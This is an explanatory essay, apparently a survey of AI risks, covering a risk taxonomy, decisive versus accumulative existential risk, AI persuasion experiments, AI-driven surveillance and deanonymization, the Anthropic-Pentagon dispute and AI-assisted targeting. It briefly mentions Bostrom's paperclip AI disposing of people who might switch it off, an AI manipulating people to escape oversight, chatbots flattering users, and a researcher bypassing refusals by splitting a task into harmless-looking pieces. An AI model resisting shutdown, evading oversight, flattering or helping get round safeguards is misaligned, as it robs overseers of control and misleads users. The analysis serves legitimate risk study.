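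Several of these ratings are debatable. Job loss is listed as unintentional because employers who replace staff with AI intend to dismiss them but don't intend mass unemployment. Autonomous weapons would count as unintentional and incompetent if a drone mistook a bus for a tank. Reach was the hardest property to apply. Chin rates both kinds of loss of control, and even biological weapons, as internalized, but it is hard to see why, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no part in making or releasing it.

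Even so, the table shows some similarities that aren't obvious from the risks' names. Surveillance and autonomous weapons differ in only one column, because in both cases somebody deliberately uses a system that works. Chin similarly groups surveillance with biological weapons, and autonomous weapons with cyberattacks. The two kinds of loss of control, however, differ in at least four columns.

Risks with similar properties may still need different remedies. A company can check its customers before it sells them a powerful biology model. The same check may be useless when the customer is a government buying AI to watch its own citizens, because that government also writes the rules.

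The last row has double entries because Chin's paper is inconsistent. Chin calls both the competency and the order of gradual loss of control "variable" in the text, but lists them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. This may be a slip, but either rating of competency is defensible. AI replaces workers because it does their jobs well, yet a society that depends on AI could also become fragile because the systems make mistakes. The rating matters because Chin recommends testing models' capabilities for "competent" risks and building more trustworthy AI for "incompetent" ones. If one author can reach two answers with the same definitions, two analysts working separately will probably disagree more often.

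### Decisive and accumulative risks

Existential risks from AI, like loss of control, can be split into sudden and gradual forms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls these decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

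The standard example of a decisive risk is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more. It also gets rid of people because they might switch it off. The harm comes from a single system that can reach every part of the economy and becomes harder to stop with each gain. On the accumulative pathway, many AI systems each damage particular institutions, and the damage spreads and compounds because the institutions depend on one another.

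Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a handful of companies control the strongest AI. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

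Most of the usual six risks contribute to this disaster, yet no AI system ever takes over. Chin cites Kasirzadeh when defining gradual loss of control, but the two ideas differ. In Chin's example, AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy and livelihoods, which could happen in an economy that runs smoothly, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with everything breaking down.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also argues that a modest shock could topple a sufficiently weakened society, but the trigger in the scenario is simultaneous blackouts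 on three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. The case is more convincing for what Kasirzadeh calls the weaker interpretation, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that people might still recover from.

The two pathways need different kinds of government oversight. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know how much damage is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later research.

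## Manipulation of beliefs and behaviour

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of disinformation leave people too distrustful to restore order once the power fails. Disinformation is one form of manipulation, which Bengio and colleagues define as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion relies on honest arguments, and the people who accept them endorse their new belief. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. A chatbot that gives a voter ten true facts in favour of a tax and leaves out ten against it hasn't lied, but the voter doesn't know the selection is one-sided.

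Accidental misinformation involves no attempt to influence anyone. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong just before the US midterm elections. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline may prevent someone from voting. A more accurate model would solve that problem, but accuracy alone would not prevent manipulation, as the tax example shows.

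### Where manipulation comes from

Some manipulation comes from people or states that use AI as a tool. Scammers and propagandists already do this, and a company could do it by changing its chatbot's hidden instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes this as a blatant version of what a company could do subtly.

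A product can also manipulate its users without anyone planning it. For example, training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to flatter them. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Many companies are starting to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations, which gives them a reason to steer users toward purchases.

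An AI system might also manipulate people for its own aims, for example to escape oversight, which is a form of loss of control.

The remedy for manipulation depends on its source. A law against covert political messaging would apply to a campaign but not to an app that has learned to make lonely users feel guilty when they log off.

### Writing and tailoring the message

To influence a population, someone has to write a message, tailor it to its readers, deliver it to them and change their minds. The change then has to last and, usually, lead to action.

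AI has made propaganda almost free to write. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written propaganda raised readers' agreement by about 21 percentage points and real covert propaganda raised it by 23. The AI text was no more persuasive, but propagandists who once had to pay writers can now produce as much text as they want.

AI can also tailor messages to each person with little effort. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier" and might change mass opinion quickly. The largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that personalisation adds little. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political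 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Some of the models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on data on age, gender and party. This information added 0.43 points to the effect on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Other studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found either a gain of about 3 points or almost none. Better profiles, which surveillance could supply, might raise these figures.

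### Changing people's minds

The number of facts mattered more than personalisation. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than this basic instruction.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade the user most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to 9. That matched a much larger commercial model, so a group with little money can build a persuasive chatbot without a major developer's permission. Commercial models may rarely refuse requests to persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier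 Large Language Models* (2026), four chatbots complied in every conversation when asked to argue for or against immigration or minimum wage policies.

The models' facts were often wrong, and the most persuasive set-ups tended to be the least accurate. An automated checker rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive techniques would move opinions by 15.9 points and get almost 30% of its claims wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

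Listeners don't seem to notice the errors. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. The four experiments in that paper, with 6,923 participants, compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders:

| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
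|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. In the coaching, most practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

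The AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These were all text conversations, and the advantage may be smaller in speech, where the listener can't skim.

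### Making the change last and getting people to act

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study that tested AI against debaters and canvassers, 2,782 participants were contacted again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

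AI can persuade people to act straight away. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In a contest with professional canvassers, AI raised 21 pence more per £1 bonus for Save the Children than a neutral conversation did. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised about 7 pence more than the neutral conversation. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

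Changing opinions and prompting action seem to work differently. In the petition study, the conversations that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and the factual approach was the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by using it to convert opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

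### Reaching enough people

In all these experiments, people were paid to have the conversation. Outside a survey, the effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have such a conversation. Suppose that 2% of voters have one and that it shifts 5% of them. That is 0.1% of the electorate, or 100,000 people in an electorate of 100 million. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 0.2 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close election.

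Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the shift to 0.2 points, but reaching 40% of voters instead of 2% would raise it to 2 points. Reach is therefore the main limit, and AI does much less to increase it. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than producing it.

The record of influence operations, which are organised and often covert attempts to sway a public, is consistent with this. AI companies that investigated operations using their models found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) judged it plausible that disinformation campaigns had little impact on election results up to early 2025. But this evidence is incomplete, because a company can't see what people do with another developer's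 open-weight model, and the most convincing AI-generated posts are probably the least likely to be recognised as such.

US campaigns have also experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). These messages reach people who would never look for a political chatbot, though recipients can ignore them.

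### Assistants and companions

A chatbot that people already use has a ready audience. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue found that about half of American adults use chatbots. Velez and colleagues tested how a company could use that access. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation.

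Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. A single open argument about the same policy moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much, among people whose assistant had behaved normally. In a vote on the policy among participants, the open argument would have shifted the result by 21 points. The estimated shift from the hidden persuasion was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

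Part of the problem was that the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested economic topics. But users who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than the rest. A typical hidden argument had only 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. A longer hidden argument would have been easier to spot. Users noticed even the mild version. They rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

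This is good evidence that a company could not easily swing an election with one discreet instruction. It is weaker evidence about a company that trained a model to persuade, or about an assistant that someone has trusted for years. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

A company could instead slant its answers when users bring up politics themselves. Such conversations are a small share of all conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with its Claude models, and requests for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and seek more of it near elections.

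However, a small share of conversations can reach a large share of people. In the experiment, 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users within eight weeks. The 2% in the worked example may therefore be too low for a popular assistant. But most of the extra voters would get a sentence or two, which persuades far less than a nine-minute argument.

AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) could have a stronger influence. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among US adult internet users, 27% have significant emotional or social ties to AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*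 (2026).

Bengio and colleagues report that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. An AI companion can also return to a subject every day, before the effect of the last conversation has faded. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect was larger among people who already trusted the assistant, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

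Most young people are not cut off from other influences. About 93% of participants in the Gallup study had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries a medium rating for AI companionship was more common than a high or low one. Participants who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't show whether the loneliness came first.

An experiment gives better evidence that AI use can affect people's social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, even though most participants used AI mainly for productivity. If assistants replace some human contact, users may also meet fewer people who would contradict what the AI tells them, but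 the experiment did not test this.

### Losing the ability to correct errors

A society can recover from a manipulated election if voters later see their mistake and can vote differently. Manipulation would be catastrophic if it caused a lasting loss of that ability. According to Bales, disinformation could damage a society's shared knowledge by leading people to believe false things or to stop trusting reliable information. Journalists, courts and scientists can expose a disastrous policy only if enough people believe them. If hardly anyone did, a government could continue the policy for decades. This would be an existential catastrophe only if society could never recover.

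One objection is that people resist persuasion. Their opinions drift back after changing, arguments they meet in passing barely affect them, and they think less of a chatbot that seems biased. Bengio and colleagues add that being wrong has worse consequences in real life than in a survey, and that competing viewpoints may limit the influence of any one source.

Even a short-lived change of opinion could matter if somebody can keep renewing it. Suppose a monthly conversation shifts opinion by 5 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects add up. The total shift then levels off at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points, for as long as the conversations continue. Velez and colleagues saw no such build-up in their weekly surveys, but their assistant's arguments were brief and rare.

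Resistance to persuasion also doesn't protect against distrust, because people who reject every claim will reject true corrections too. Competing viewpoints help only while they exist, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for.

The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. In a study of 2,190 people cited by Bengio and colleagues, a three-turn conversation with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later.

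None of this evidence shows a society losing its ability to correct errors. That outcome seems to depend less on how persuasive one model is than on whether people keep independent sources to check it against. Warning labels on AI-generated content have not been shown to reduce manipulation. Outside audits look more promising, because any slant a company gives a chatbot appears in its answers. Auditors could ask every major assistant the same political questions each week and publish any sudden change in the answers. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's own checks for political bias, but a company that wanted to manipulate its users could not be relied on to report it.

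## Surveillance

Personal data did little to make the chatbots in those experiments more persuasive, but governments have uses for it that don't depend on persuasion. For example, police can use it to identify and arrest the organisers of a protest.

Surveillance has four steps: collecting data, identifying the people it describes, inferring things they did not disclose, and acting on the result. Computers made the first step cheap decades ago, but the others mostly needed staff to read, listen and judge. The number of staff therefore limited how many people a state could watch closely, and AI largely removes that limit.

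### Collecting data

Data collection is the part of surveillance that AI changes least, because phones, cameras and websites already record more than any agency's staff could examine. But AI makes the data more valuable, and Bales argues that its ability to draw inferences from online activity creates an incentive to record more of that activity.

Much of this data is for sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the same point to a court in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). They cited a September 2025 news report that the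 US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day.

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, senators from both parties said that the company Flock's fast-growing network of AI-driven cameras could violate constitutional privacy rights (News From The States, *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say*, 2026).

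### Identifying people

Data without names can still identify people. In one set of mobile phone records, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. Anonymous writing used to be safer, because tracing it to its writer took a skilled investigator.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their anonymised posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they could check the answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent then searched the web for the person. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human might have needed hours.

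The researchers also built a method for searching large collections of profiles. A model extracts clues such as occupation, interests and writing style, and a search finds profiles with similar clues. A reasoning model then compares the best candidates, and the system discards low-confidence matches. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Without the reasoning step, the new method linked only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from automating the judgment of which profiles match.

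These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding. On the harder task of matching the same person's accounts across film forums on Reddit, the method found only 2.8% of the matches at the same accuracy. But an agent seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them.

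If the Hacker News results held for a million accounts, an agency could identify about 670,000 people for $1 million to $4 million. It would also link about 74,000 accounts to the wrong people.

### Reading and inferring

AI can then infer what people have not said. Bales cites studies in which AI inferred facts about people's mental health from their social media posts. Amodei worries that AI can combine scattered records, each harmless alone, into a picture of a person's whole life. For example, weekly visits to one address, a few book purchases and a change in whom someone phones might together suggest that they have joined a banned party.

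Reading everything a population writes is much cheaper now than when people had to do the reading. For a rough calculation, suppose a government wants to read everything that ten million people write, and each writes 10,000 words a day, which is a generous estimate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 830,000 readers to cover the 100 billion words written each day, or one reader for every 12 people it watches. At $100 a day each, they would cost $83 million a day.

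Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the same 100 billion words are about 133 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens for a small model, reading them would cost about $13,300 a day, or roughly $5 million a year, which is less than 1/6,000 of the cost of the human readers. A stronger model at $10 per million tokens could then reread the most suspicious 1% for another $13,300 a day.

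These sums leave out the cost of obtaining the messages and writing up the results. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, many governments could afford it.

### Acting on the result

The ACLU and CDT cite several 2025 reports of US agencies acting on such analysis. The Associated Press reported that the Border Patrol was monitoring drivers across the country and detaining people whose travel patterns looked suspicious. Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and then revoke their visas.

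Errors matter most at this step. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are planning an attack, and a model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are plotters. A government that needs evidence against each person must then investigate about 100,000 people, which again takes a large staff, but one that mainly wants to frighten its critics can punish everyone on the list. Errors therefore do less to restrain the governments most likely to abuse surveillance.

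### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with local government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*).

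Local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest later. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the technology suppressed it. The likely reason, according to Laursen in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, is that people are less willing to protest in public when the police can easily identify them. The purchases also helped Chinese AI companies innovate, so unrest may lead to better tools for preventing it.

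The study has limits as evidence about the future. Its protest data come from news reports, so some of the decline in protests could be a decline in coverage. Local governments also bought high-resolution cameras after unrest, and the software may have been less effective without them. The study measures the number of local protests, not whether a regime survives. On the other hand, the contracts predate today's language models. Facial recognition identifies people who have already come out to protest, whereas a system that reads messages could identify them while they were still planning to.

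### How misrule could become hard to reverse

To remove a bad government, people have to discover that others share their discontent, agree on a plan and turn up. Anyone who can read their messages can interfere at each stage. Crowds used to offer some protection. If the police can identify and punish 500 people, each member of a crowd of 100,000 runs a 0.5% risk, and the risk falls as the crowd grows. If cameras identify everyone and a computer can impose the punishment, for example by cancelling passports, a bigger crowd is no safer. People who expect this stay at home, and the government may have to punish hardly anyone.

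The people who carried out surveillance were also a check on it. Among 830,000 readers, some would sympathise with the people they were reading about, and a few might talk to a journalist. The public learned about much of the US National Security Agency's bulk data collection because one contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents in 2013. A state that uses language models to do the reading has to trust far fewer people with its secrets.

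If nobody can organise against a government, its worst policies can continue for as long as it lasts. Bales counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but permanence is the least certain part of this pathway. Dictatorships also end through coups, lost wars, economic collapse and the deaths of rulers, and watching ordinary citizens prevents none of these. A ruler could watch generals and ministers too, which would make a coup harder. But whoever runs that system becomes a possible rival, unless AI runs it too.

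Surveillance could also cause harm in democracies, where the ACLU and CDT expect it to discourage people from speaking freely. This effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to attend a meeting or publish an article leave no record of the decision.

### The security case

Governments also have good reasons to watch people. An agent that can unmask a dissident for $4 can also unmask someone threatening to attack a school. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The case for surveillance grows stronger if technology lets small groups kill very large numbers of people. Some proposals for preventing the misuse of AI would also require more surveillance.

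Watching particular suspects is easier to justify than watching everyone. Prior evidence against a suspect greatly reduces the false alarms in the calculation above, and a judge would also ask for it before issuing a warrant.

The United States is debating whether intelligence agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans in communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, including messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Agencies currently search these messages for Americans without a warrant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) supports a bill that would require one, except in emergencies. Opponents in Congress say the bill would slow urgent investigations. A government oversight board found in 2023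 that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. That finding suggests a warrant rule would weaken security relatively little, though it doesn't show that there would be no loss.

### What the law has achieved

Legal limits have mostly restricted how agencies obtain data, and agencies have found other ways to get it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's location history from a phone company. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that intelligence agencies read such rulings narrowly and buy similar records from data brokers instead.

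Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but collection can continue until March 2027 under existing court approvals. In 2025 a federal judge held that searching the database for an American requires a warrant, but the court that oversees the programme disagrees. The oversight board can no longer issue critical reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

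Older rules were also written on the assumption that analysis was slow. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models on foreign intelligence data erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) wants to widen the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, and add independent oversight. An agency can now learn far more from data it already holds, so a rule on analysis would close a gap left by rules on collection.

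### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can set limits too. In 2026, one company's attempt to do so led to a legal dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the history in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

From March 2025 the Defense Department used versions of Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both exceptions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered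 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company.

The two sides' public statements on surveillance are closer than this suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it. Amodei objected that some of it is legal, because agencies may buy the data. If he is right, a contract for all lawful uses would let an agency buy location records and use a model to turn them into profiles of millions of people. The spokesman's assurance would then depend on the department's intentions, which a later secretary could change.

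The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected governments should decide how to use their tools because they answer to voters for that use, while a software company does not. The district court agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but objected to it punishing Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally by penalising the company for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

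But in a separate case under a different statute, a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

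Neither case settles how far a government may use AI to watch its own citizens. A supplier's refusal is also a weak limit when the government can turn to another supplier. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

### Technical limits

Technical protections have a mixed record. Encryption can keep a message from being read in transit, but it doesn't protect what people post publicly or the location data their apps sell. Redaction failed to protect at least some of the interviewed scientists. AI models sometimes refuse to identify people, but an earlier researcher got around the safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that each looked harmless.

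Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective defence for supposedly anonymous databases has been to avoid releasing the data, and they think people should now consider the same for text. That would harm online forums, which consist of what their members write, and would silence some people who speak only because they are anonymous.

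## Autonomous weapons and military decision systems

Lethal autonomous warfare was one of two uses of its AI that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, along with mass surveillance of Americans. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action, and a person decides whether to follow the recommendation. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, but approving a bad recommendation without checking it can kill just as many people.

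### Degrees of human involvement

Military writers usually distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can't fire until a person approves the particular target. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself, but a supervisor can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after launch.

The war in Ukraine gives developers a strong reason to reduce human involvement. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones now let the pilot choose a target and then use software to fly the last stretch if the link fails. The pilot then can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases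 in conflict zones, but not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

A human in the loop may have little real influence. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven targeting system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes to review each target, though planners may have approved many of them before the war began.

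Even with enough time, a reviewer may miss the system's mistakes. Someone who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely, and may have to explain any delay to a superior. The reviewer also needs information that the system lacked. A person who checks a recommendation against the same outdated photograph the system used will probably make the same mistake.

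### Why most of the people a system flags may be civilians

Targeting software has the same problem with false alarms as software that searches a whole population for people planning an attack. Suppose an army screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets and the rest are civilians, with software that is 99% accurate for both groups. It correctly flags 99 of the targets, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 civilians, or 999 people. About 91% of the 1,098 people it flags are therefore civilians.

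The result depends on the base rate, the share of lawful targets among the people screened. It also depends on what happens to the list afterwards:

| Situation | Lawful targets flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, 100 of them lawful targets | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| The same, after an independent second check that is also 99% accurate | 98 | 10 | 9% |
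| The same, after a second check that repeats the system's errors | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 1,000 people, 500 of them lawful targets | 495 | 5 | 1% |

The same software is therefore far more dangerous when an army searches a city for hidden fighters than when it attacks a trench line. A developer's accuracy figure is a poor guide to civilian deaths unless the army also knows the base rate. The second and third rows differ only in whether the reviewer has independent evidence. Having that evidence matters more than whether a human formally makes the decision.

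### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-known case of a possible targeting error involving AI occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

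The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps staff analyse intelligence and choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, which makes this a case of decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

Most of what is known about the strike's cause comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The headline goes too far, because the officials treated AI as one cause among several.

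Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

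As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike, according to Newsweek. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

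Old data caused terrible targeting mistakes before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office. If the leaked account of the Minab strike is right, AI probably removed the hours in which an analyst might have noticed that the building was a school. Requiring someone to check recent images of every target might have helped, but requiring human approval would not have, because a human apparently did approve the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

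### Errors at scale

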